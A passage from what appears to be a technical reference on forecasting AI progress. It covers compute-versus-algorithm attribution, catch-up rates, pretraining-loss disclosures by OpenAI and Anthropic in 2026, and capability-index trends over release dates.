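| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 5-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 2.5-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 1.6-fold |

If every model's compute had been exactly on the trend, all five rows would fit the data equally well, which statisticians call collinearity. The last column, $10^{g/k}$, varies most because a lower $k$ also means a higher $g$.

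Real models do depart from the trend, but the departures may not determine $k$ very precisely. If 25 models have exactly known compute, with a standard deviation of 0.5 powers of ten around the compute trend and 0.2 units in scores around the curve, the standard error of $k$ is $0.2 / (0.5 \times \sqrt{25}) = 0.08$. An estimate of 0.39 would then have a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.55, which corresponds to a yearly compute saving between 2-fold and about 50-fold.

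The departures can also mislead, because a developer that uses more compute than its rivals may also have better algorithms, and a regression would then attribute the effect of both to compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho accepts this criticism of an earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated a threefold yearly saving in compute. That paper assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Parker Whitfill of MIT argued that the resulting bias could go in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

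### Leaving out the date

A 2025 forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, regresses the logarithm of METR's time horizons on the logarithm of Epoch AI's training compute estimates, without accounting for release dates. The slope was 0.694, so a tenfold increase in compute went with a $10^{0.694}$, or about fivefold, increase in the length of task that models could complete. Compute accounted for 73% of the variation.

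The "kind of" in the title is there because the author could not separate compute from better algorithms. Qwen2 72B, for example, used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but could complete much longer tasks. When compute stays on its trend, a regression without dates estimates

$$k + \frac{g}{h}$$

which is the compute slope plus all the algorithmic progress that arrives while compute grows tenfold.

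The fivefold figure therefore nearly restates the trend over time. If compute grows fivefold a year, a slope of 0.694 means task length triples each year, doubling about every seven and a half months. According to Ho and colleagues, METR's trend, which uses only release dates, had a doubling time of seven months before a possible acceleration in 2024.

The author extrapolated the line to tasks that would take a person 100 years, got a requirement of about 10³⁵ FLOP, and concluded that superintelligence was a very long way off unless the trend broke. But models would need that much compute only if the two trends continued together. If compute growth slowed and algorithms kept improving, models would reach that task length with less compute.

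The result also depended on which models were included. The regression omitted o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude 4 models because Epoch AI had no compute figures for them. Using only four GPT models, the author got a better fit and a smaller multiplier of 3.2.

### Measuring the slope within model families

Ho and colleagues avoid much of the collinearity by measuring the compute slope where algorithms do not change. They write

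$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b_m$$

where $b_m$ is the algorithmic quality of model $m$, including the quality of its data. Because they use natural logarithms, their $k$ has to be multiplied by 2.3 to give the gain per tenfold increase in compute. The estimate has two steps:

1. **Find $k$.** Within a family, $b$ is constant, so the slope of score against log compute is $k$. The slopes were 0.18 for Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. They average 0.168, or 0.39 per tenfold.
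2. **Find the trend in $b$.** For every other model with a compute estimate, subtract $k \ln F$ from its score. Then fit a line to what remains against release date, using the models that were the most capable when they came out. This line rises by 0.297 units a year.

To turn 0.297 units into a compute saving, the researchers ask how much extra compute would have produced the same gain:

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

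The compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of about six each year. The main estimate excludes distilled models because their compute figures omit the compute used for the larger model.

Here is the second step applied to actual models. Epoch AI's figures are 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, and Ho and colleagues put GPT-5 at about a fifth of Grok 4's compute. The average slope gives the following comparison with GPT-4.

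| | Grok 4 (July 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in score since GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| Compute relative to GPT-4 | 24 times | 5 times |
| Part of the gain due to compute | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Remainder, per year | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Yearly fall in compute needed | 2.7-fold | 7-fold |

Two models released a month apart give very different estimates, mainly because their compute differs. This is why Ho and colleagues fit a line through many models, and why errors in individual compute figures matter. Overestimating a model's compute by a factor of four makes its $b$ 0.23 units too low, which is most of a year's progress. Kaplan's remark that public compute estimates for Claude models are typically too high suggests that this method understates recent algorithmic progress, at least where it relies on such estimates.

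#### Why the range runs from 1 to 50

The sixfold figure is a central estimate with a very wide range around it.

| Family used for the slope | $k$ (natural log) | Yearly rise in $b$ (95% interval) | Yearly compute saving (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

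The lowest value comes from the steepest slope and the slowest plausible trend, which give $e^{0.05/0.20} \approx 1.3$, or 1 after rounding. The highest comes from the flattest slope and the fastest trend, which give $e^{0.49/0.12}$, or about 59 using the rounded inputs shown here. The rise in $b$ varies much less, from 0.05 to 0.49 units a year. Most of the spread in the last column comes from dividing by an uncertain $k$ and then exponentiating. The intervals may still be too narrow, because they include scatter in the trend of $b$ but not the error in a slope fitted to only four models.

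Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope than of the other two. They could not explain why it was so low, since as far as they knew Meta had not distilled the smaller models, but they had no strong reason to exclude it.

They also tried two simpler regressions. One fits a single compute slope to all models and ignores dates, as the forum post did, before estimating the trend in $b$. The other fits compute and date together. Comparing them with the family method shows what the data can and can't determine. (The slope in the last row is the one implied by the other two figures.)

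| Method | Gain per tenfold compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly compute saving | Total yearly gain if compute grows 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, slope fitted without dates | 0.51 | 0.21 | 2.7-fold | 0.57 |
| Slope from Llama families | 0.39 | 0.30 | 6-fold | 0.57 |
| All models, compute and date together | 0.28 | 0.37 | 20-fold | 0.57 |

The three methods give the same total but divide it differently between compute and better algorithms and data. Leaving out dates raises the compute slope, as Ho and colleagues point out. Including them may lower it, because of random error in the compute figures. The family estimate falls between the two, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't prove it right.

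### Do closed models have the same slope?

The second step assumes that Meta's slope also holds for the frontier, where most models are closed, and outsiders can't check this directly. If the true slope for closed models were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the yearly compute saving would be half as large, as the first table in this section shows.

Even open models give some reason for doubt. The Llama 3.1 slope is only 60% of the Llama 2 slope, though both families come from the same company. When Ho and colleagues allowed distilled models, they could add Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, whose slope of 0.15 was within the range of the Llama families. That is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence about OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

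The way Meta trains a model family may also affect the slope. The compute figures for Llama 3.1 imply that all sizes were trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the smallest had far more data per parameter than the largest. A larger model in the family benefits from a more efficient balance of parameters and data as well as from more compute. This would make $k$ too high to apply to a developer that keeps the balance fixed as it scales up.

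Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for recent models. A commenter on *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* argued that slopes are likely to change once developers spend as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, which would make earlier trends a poor guide. None of the three Llama families comes from that period.

A developer could do much to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms and data without revealing how much compute it uses. The slope of scores against log compute depends only on compute ratios, so the developer would only need to disclose that, for example, the largest model of a generation used eight times as much compute as the smallest, and that both used the same training recipe. Outsiders could measure the scores themselves.

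### The dispute over catching up

Analysts can also measure algorithmic progress without a compute slope. They choose a capability level, find the first model to reach it, and track how much less compute later models need to reach it.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) did this with Epoch AI's compute estimates and scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.) For models released from 2023 to 2025, the required compute fell by 16- to 60-fold a year. The 2024 paper's estimate was threefold a year, for pretraining from 2012 to 2023.

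One critic replied that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the result. Many people think Meta and xAI used a great deal of compute on these models to make up for inefficient algorithms. If so, a later model that matched them with much less compute would partly be catching up with what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could already do. When the post's author reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell from about 58-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then accepted that their claim was wrong.

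The critic's other objection, that estimates for individual capability levels ranged from 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year, is harder to answer. The range suggests that the method is very sensitive to a few points. Ho and colleagues also got widely varying values when they tried the method, from 2-fold to 400-fold with a median of about 10-fold. They note that comparing Grok 4 with GPT-5, released a month later with a fifth of the compute, would imply a $5^{12}$-fold, or 240 million-fold, reduction in compute a year.

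Leaving out models with undisclosed compute can make this method overstate or understate progress. OpenAI's o1 was probably the first model at Grok 3's level and may have used less compute, but it couldn't be included because its compute was undisclosed. With o1 in the data, Grok 3 would not have set the starting point, and the measured fall would have been smaller. The missing models could also hide progress, because closed developers may have reached some levels with less compute than any model in the data. The critic expected missing models to hide progress more often than exaggerate it.

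Catch-up rates also include gains that don't improve frontier models. A small model distilled from a large one can match an older model with very little compute, but the large one has to be trained first. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with 3% of the compute. Reasoning models reach a given score with less training compute partly by using more compute when they answer.

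The critic and the post's author disagreed less in practice than their headline numbers suggest. The critic predicted that the compute needed to match a DeepSeek model of September 2025 would fall about 13-fold in a year, and the post's author thought that quite likely. After reviewing the published estimates and allowing for post-training, Anson Ho's best guess is a 10-fold fall a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

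### Training old recipes again

Experiments avoid collinearity because the researcher chooses the compute, the algorithms and the data separately. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from a 9-billion-token collection of pages linked on Reddit to heavily filtered scrapes of the whole web.

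Patel and Han compared models by their average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because the models had learned from different text and prediction error on a fixed text would not have been a fair test. Using benchmarks made the results noisier. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold over the period, and better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, since the sum of a data effect and a model effect accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

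Together, these savings multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* similarly estimates about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. Ho and colleagues' sixfold annual rate would give about 47,000-fold over six years, about a thousand times what Patel and Han found.

Part of the gap must come from what the experiment left out, including reinforcement learning and synthetic data. The experiment's small scale also matters, though it could affect the two components differently. Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste, while large models can absorb worse data and may suffer if strict filtering forces a developer to repeat the same text many times. Many model improvements, by contrast, have made large runs possible, for instance by keeping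 training stable, and a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP captures little of that benefit. The 12.0 and 3.7 figures are therefore a poor guide to the split at 10²⁶ FLOP.

### When better algorithms change the slope

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether the value of an algorithm depends on scale. They measured how much compute various changes saved in small language models. Most saved less than half the compute, and together they reduced it 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, the main design for language models before 2017. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, so combining results from individual experiments in this way exaggerates progress.

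They then compared LSTMs with transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, at several scales. After subtracting the error that no model can remove, prediction error fell as a power of compute for both, but faster for transformers. If the exponents are $\alpha_{\text{old}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{new}}$, the compute saving at a given scale is

$$\text{saving} \propto F^{\,1 - \alpha_{\text{old}}/\alpha_{\text{new}}}$$

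The compute saving from the new design stays constant if both designs have the same scaling exponent, but grows as compute increases if the new design's exponent is larger. In the experiments, the saving rose from 7.9-fold at a weaker level of performance to 29-fold at a stronger one.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to about 10²² FLOP, typical compute for notable models in 2023, and account for a 3,360-fold saving in compute since the LSTM era. The switch to transformers and a 2022 correction to the rule developers used to balance parameters and data together make up 88% of that saving on a logarithmic scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took years partly because the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large.

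The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so estimating the saving at 10²² FLOP takes a long extrapolation, and a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the result. Epoch AI described the extrapolation in an earlier version as heroic because it spanned about five powers of ten. The finding that the saving grows with scale is better supported than the estimate of the total saving.

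#### What this does to a constant slope

The curve in this reference assumes that new algorithms raise the line by the same amount at every level of compute. If the benefit grows with scale, the line also gets steeper. In an invented example, old algorithms gain 10 points per tenfold increase in compute and new ones gain 12:

| Training compute | Score with old algorithms | Score with new algorithms | Compute saving |
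|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 120 | 124 | 2.5-fold |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 140 | 148 | 6.3-fold |

Suppose the frontier moved from 10²⁴ FLOP with old algorithms to 10²⁶ with new ones, a gain of 28 points. An analyst who uses the old algorithms' slope attributes 20 points to compute and 8 to algorithms. With the new algorithms' slope, the split is 24 and 4. Four of the points depend on both changes, so the analyst can't assign them to either one alone, even with better compute figures.

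A forecast should use the slope for current algorithms, and the Llama families are no longer current. Their slopes also show no sign of rising over time, since the newest family, Llama 3.1, has the lowest. That isn't strong evidence against steepening, because Llama 3.1 also covers higher levels of compute, where returns may be smaller. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a changing slope would undermine their method, but they did not have enough data to test for one.

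Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with ever more compute. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but they have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the distortion is small if a company compares each year's algorithms with the previous year's. In his invented example, compute triples between two models, and the newer algorithms reduce the compute needed 3.3-fold at the new scale and 2.5-fold at the old one.

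#### Progress that depends on compute

If most gains from algorithms appear only at larger scales, progress might slow when growth in compute slows. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in compute, more than the passage of time, may explain most measured algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reaches a related conclusion using a model in which investment in compute also produces better algorithms. Since time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the paper derives that growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute.

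The forecast for a slowdown in compute growth depends on whether algorithmic progress slows too. With the average Llama slope, a fall in compute growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year reduces the yearly gain from 0.57 to 0.45 units if algorithms improve independently of compute growth, and to 0.32 if their progress is proportional to it. In the proportional case, the right slope for the forecast is $k + g/h$, which is what a regression without dates estimates, even though this slope doesn't isolate the effect of compute.

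Epoch AI points to evidence against a strict link. In the year before its February 2026 article, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, and the article suggests better data as the more likely cause. But companies were still buying more compute for experiments, so algorithmic progress could depend on total research compute rather than the size of the largest run.

### Kaplan's view

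Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, but in Ho and colleagues' central estimate, algorithms and data account for about 52% of the yearly gain when compute grows fivefold. That share, $g/(kh + g)$, rises whenever compute growth slows, even if algorithms improve no faster. If the compute of leading models grew only 1.6-fold a year, the share would be 79% with the same $k$ and $g$. Kaplan also has access to training records that outsiders lack, and may be describing a later period than Ho and colleagues studied.

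A period in which capability rose but compute didn't would be ideal for isolating the effect of better algorithms and data. Kaplan's statement that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP suggests that there may have been such a period. Outsiders still can't separate the effects for the strongest models, because they don't know how much compute those models took. Claude Fable 5 scores about 23 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama models gained an average of 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, compute explains less than a fifth of the 23-point gain if Fable 5 took 10²⁶ FLOP, half if it took about 6 × 10²⁶, and more than half if it took 10²⁷.

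## Pretraining loss as a substitute for compute

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining loss of their models, which they had previously kept almost as secret as compute. Loss depends on how much compute a developer used and how well it used it. A forecaster can therefore use loss in a scaling curve when the compute figure is missing, but the curve won't isolate the effect of the amount of compute.

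### What loss measures

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives a probability to every possible next token. The evaluator notes the probability that it gave to "chocolate", takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results over all the tokens in a test text:

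$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers also call this average "cross-entropy loss" or "log-perplexity", and lower is better. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means it typically gave 47%.

Developers measure pretraining loss on text held out of the training data, after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. Unlike a benchmark score, this loss therefore excludes gains from later training or from reasoning before answering.

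### Why loss can't separate compute from algorithms

Within a fixed training method, loss falls predictably as compute grows. A common form for the curve is a power law with a floor:

$$L = L_{\min} + A\,(qF)^{-\alpha}$$

$F$ is training compute, and $L_{\min}$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. $A$ and $\alpha$ set the height and steepness of the curve. The efficiency $q$ is 1 for a reference method, and 5 for a method that needs a fifth of the compute to reach the same loss. Solving for the two causes gives

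$$\log_{10} q + \log_{10} F = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log_{10}\frac{A}{L - L_{\min}}$$

A measured loss determines only the sum on the left. Suppose a reference method reaches a loss of 0.90 with 10²⁵ FLOP, $L_{\min}$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. A new model with a loss of 0.818 could have used the reference method with 10²⁶ FLOP, a method five times as efficient with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or a method ten times as efficient with 10²⁵ FLOP.

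Even the combined gain from compute and efficiency is uncertain if the loss floor is unknown. With a floor of 0.6 and the same $\alpha$, the fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.818 would represent a roughly 24-fold gain instead of a tenfold one.

A developer can separate the two by using its own records to make the year-on-year comparison that Davidson describes. An outsider would need to know both the older method's scaling curve and the newer model's actual compute.

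### OpenAI's figures

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published losses for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. 机器之心 reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model.

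Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of AI's abilities come from training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly put those abilities to use. On this view, progress in prediction is the best guide to progress in AI. Pachocki wants developers to compare losses and use them in shared safety standards. Kaplan describes the proposal as common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

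Some of the reasons for using loss apply equally to forecasting. Loss summarizes broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as quickly as benchmarks. It is also available before the developer finishes the model, so it could give early warning of abilities that no one has tested for yet.

The warning would be vague, though. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI associates a loss of about 0.76 with groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The first association was made only after the results. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, records the response of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

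### The break in February 2026

METR fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

The loss in the first line fell unevenly. GPT-4 already had a loss of about 0.91 in March 2023, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, was little better. So most of the fall before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and OpenAI's base models hardly improved after that, except for the very large GPT-4.5.

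gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that public information explains most of the jump, and criticises METR for leaving this explanation out. On this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Having solved its pretraining problems, the company could apply all that research together and also use computing capacity that had built up in the meantime, in a few successively larger runs. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, which would fit the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, only that other explanations should have to beat it.

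If gw is right, the slope since February is a poor guide to the future, because OpenAI can use up a backlog only once. The average slope since GPT-4 would be a better guide. Loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 0.04 a year. From Astra's 0.761, OpenAI's released models would reach 0.70 in about five months at METR's recent rate and in about a year and a half at the average rate. The unreleased model was already halfway to 0.70 in November, but developers have such models some months before they release them, so this one data point doesn't show which rate will hold.

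Alternatively, AI tools may have made pretraining research faster, in which case the steep fall could continue. We can't distinguish this from a backlog using the loss figures, because both raise $q$ in the formula and larger runs raise $F$ at the same time.

The jump might also be partly an artefact of the test, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. One version of this concern is that newer models train on more code, so a test made of code overstates their general improvement. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for that. An uncorrected change would affect the flat part of the curve more than the recent fall.

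Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would do much to settle the dispute. OpenAI's recent models would lie further along the old curve if they only used more compute, and below it if the method had improved. As with slopes within a model family, ratios of compute would be enough. To distinguish a backlog from faster research, outsiders would also need to know when the company found each improvement, for example from small test runs of its method at regular intervals.

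### Anthropic's figures

Kaplan responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's losses, which are in different units from OpenAI's. The table gives some of the values that 机器之心 took from the charts. The outlet dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic released it on November 9. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Loss (Anthropic's units) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
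| Claude 1 (March 2023) | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (August 2026) | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

机器之心 describes the curve as falling much more steeply in 2026, but the evidence for an acceleration at Anthropic comes mostly from a short period and from models that outsiders would normally not know about. Among released models, the change is modest. Claude Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5 in June had the same loss, and loss fell by 0.013 in the seven months from April to the release of Fable 5.2 in November, slightly slower than between Claude 1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's unreleased models improved by the same amount in only three months,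 from August to November.

### Where loss and capability come apart

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to basing a limit on it, and gives three drawbacks.

The first matters most to forecasters. Loss doesn't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, as 机器之心 and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) report it, makes this plain:

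| Model | Loss (OpenAI's units) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it. Across the three Claude Sonnet models from 3.5 to 3.7, scores rose by about 10 points while the loss stayed the same.

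The same fall in loss does not always go with the same gain in capability. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model, each fall of 0.01 in loss went with a gain of 3.6 points. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, it went with a gain of 1.9 points, although Astra presumably also had better post-training. A line drawn through the first pair and extended to Astra's loss would have predicted a score of 178, very close to the actual 176.4. The match would have been luck, because the same line gives 128 for o3, which is 21 points too low.

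Loss and capability scores also accelerated at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four capability measures, including the ECI, sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) traces the 2024 break in the ECI to OpenAI, and finds a similar doubling of pace at Anthropic only in late 2025. OpenAI's capability scores therefore sped up while its loss was almost flat. When its loss began to fall quickly in 2026, the ECI did not speed up nearly as much, which METR also observed, according to 机器之心. Someone watching only the loss curve would have missed the first acceleration and might have overestimated the second.

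Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. They could change how the learning rate declines at the end of training, add other training objectives or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format, all without weakening the final product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would cost a developer almost nothing. Making a capability index look worse is harder, because it requires either a worse product or a false report. No developer now has much reason to inflate its loss, but if a limit came into force, a flattening loss curve could reflect either slower progress or a changed method of measurement.

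The third drawback is that a limit on loss would push developers towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. He offers preliminary evidence that larger Claude models from the same generation behave better in automated alignment tests. Because of this shift, a relationship between loss and capability fitted to past models would probably fail under such a limit, when policymakers would need it to predict the limit's effect.

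### Progress at a fixed loss

A forecaster can allow for post-training by including release date alongside loss:

$$C = c - sL + p\,t$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $s$ is the gain in capability per unit decrease in loss, and $p$ is the yearly gain in capability among models with the same loss. This equation resembles the original scaling curve but divides progress differently. In the original, $g$ covers all improvements in algorithms and data. Here, $L$ reflects the effects of both compute and pretraining improvements, and $p$ mainly covers reinforcement learning and the use of more computation when answering.

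In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted this equation to 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The base models are downloadable, so Ivanov measured every loss directly, on code, web text and miscellaneous data published after all the models' training data ended. Loss and date together accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI scores.

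At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 ECI points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the frontier of open reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The ratio is 52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%. Roughly half of recent progress in open models would therefore have continued even if their base models had stopped getting better at prediction.

This result avoids the largest problem in regressions on compute, since Ivanov didn't have to rely on estimates of the regressor. But loss on a few datasets is an imperfect measure of a base model's quality. If newer base models are better in ways that loss doesn't capture, the regression attributes those gains to release date, and 52% is too high.

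Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed models, and OpenAI's history suggests that no single figure does. Almost all of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3, over about a year, came at a fixed loss. In 2026, the share of gains made at a fixed loss was probably much lower, because OpenAI's base models had started to improve again. The estimate also describes a period when developers could freely improve both stages of training. If a limit stopped them from improving one, they would probably put more effort into the other.

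Ivanov got nearly the same estimate when measuring loss on web text instead of code, so testing on code, as OpenAI did, may not distort the trend much, at least if closed models behave like open ones.

Loss alone is not enough to forecast what would happen if compute growth slowed, because the forecaster also needs to know how much of the fall in loss came from compute, and that depends on $q$ and $F$. Loss is more useful for questions about the base model as a whole, such as how capable a model will be after the usual post-training.

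### Comparing laboratories

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company uses its own test data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 therefore don't mean that Anthropic's model predicts text three times as well.

Some of the difference in loss between laboratories comes from their tokenizers and is easy to remove. A tokenizer that puts more text into each token makes each token harder to predict. Suppose one company's tokens average four characters and another's average five. If both models predict the same text equally well, and the first has a loss of 0.80 per token, the second has a loss of 1.00. Dividing each loss by the average number of characters per token gives 0.20 in both cases. Ivanov made this kind of correction before comparing open models from different developers.

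Differences between test texts are harder to deal with. Some code is repetitive and easy to predict, and a model may have seen similar code in training. oaoage reports that outsiders can still compare the slopes of the two companies' curves, but the slopes aren't comparable if a fall of 0.01 represents a larger improvement on one company's text than on the other's. A simple change of units doesn't affect the ratio between two periods at the same company, such as METR's sevenfold increase.

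One existing common test, Paloma (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), measures how well models predict text from 546 English and code domains, because results on one kind of text may not carry over to others. Since a public test set may end up in frontier models' training data, developers would need to test their base models on text written after training and publish the loss per character. Outsiders generally can't run this test, because companies don't offer access to their base models. Independent evaluators working inside the companies might be able to. According to 机器之心, both OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to such an arrangement.

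With such a test, outsiders could measure open models with published compute on the same scale as closed ones. They could fit a curve of loss against compute to an open model family and use it to find how much compute that family's method would have needed to match a closed model. This equivalent compute, $qF$ in the formula, would not give the closed model's actual compute, but it would make even a loose bound on that compute informative. For example, if the open method would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to match a Claude model, and Anthropic confirmed that it used less than 10²⁶ for that model, outsiders would know that Anthropic's pretraining was at least ten times as efficient as the open method.

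## Forecasting from dates and index scores

Forecasters who don't know a model's compute or loss can plot a capability index against release dates and extend the line. They can also use the index to predict how well a model with a given score would do at something harder, such as a long software project. Together, the two steps predict task performance from a release date, but each adds error, and the first works only while developers' undisclosed inputs keep growing as before.

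### The trend in release dates

Epoch AI fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, using only those that set a record on the ECI when they came out. The line for the 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises 14 points a year. The line for the ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises 6 points a year.

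Much of the difference in improvement rates between reasoning and non-reasoning models comes from GPT-4. It scored 126.2, and the next record, set by Claude 3 Opus almost a year later, was only 0.3 points higher, so any trend line that starts at GPT-4 will be fairly flat. Without GPT-4, non-reasoning models improved by about 11 points a year in Epoch AI's data. Reasoning models still improved faster, but the gap is much smaller than in the headline figures.

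The table extends each line to November 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.

| Line extended | Points a year | Expected record |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models | 6.4 | 146 |
| Non-reasoning models without GPT-4 | 10.8 | 156 |
| Reasoning models | 14.2 | 168 |

Fable 5.2 scored 174. The reasoning line came closest, but the score still arrived about five months earlier than the line predicted. It was at the upper edge of Epoch AI's 90% interval for a record on that date, which ran from 164.5 to 174.1. The previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, was also above the line. In mid-August the same line had looked too high, because it had reached 164.5 while the record was still Fable 5's 162.5. Records come in jumps, so a forecaster who checks a trend on a single day can easily misjudge it.

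Bogaart and colleagues call Fable 5.2's score just one data point. Even if the trend hasn't changed, about one record in twenty should land above a 90% interval.

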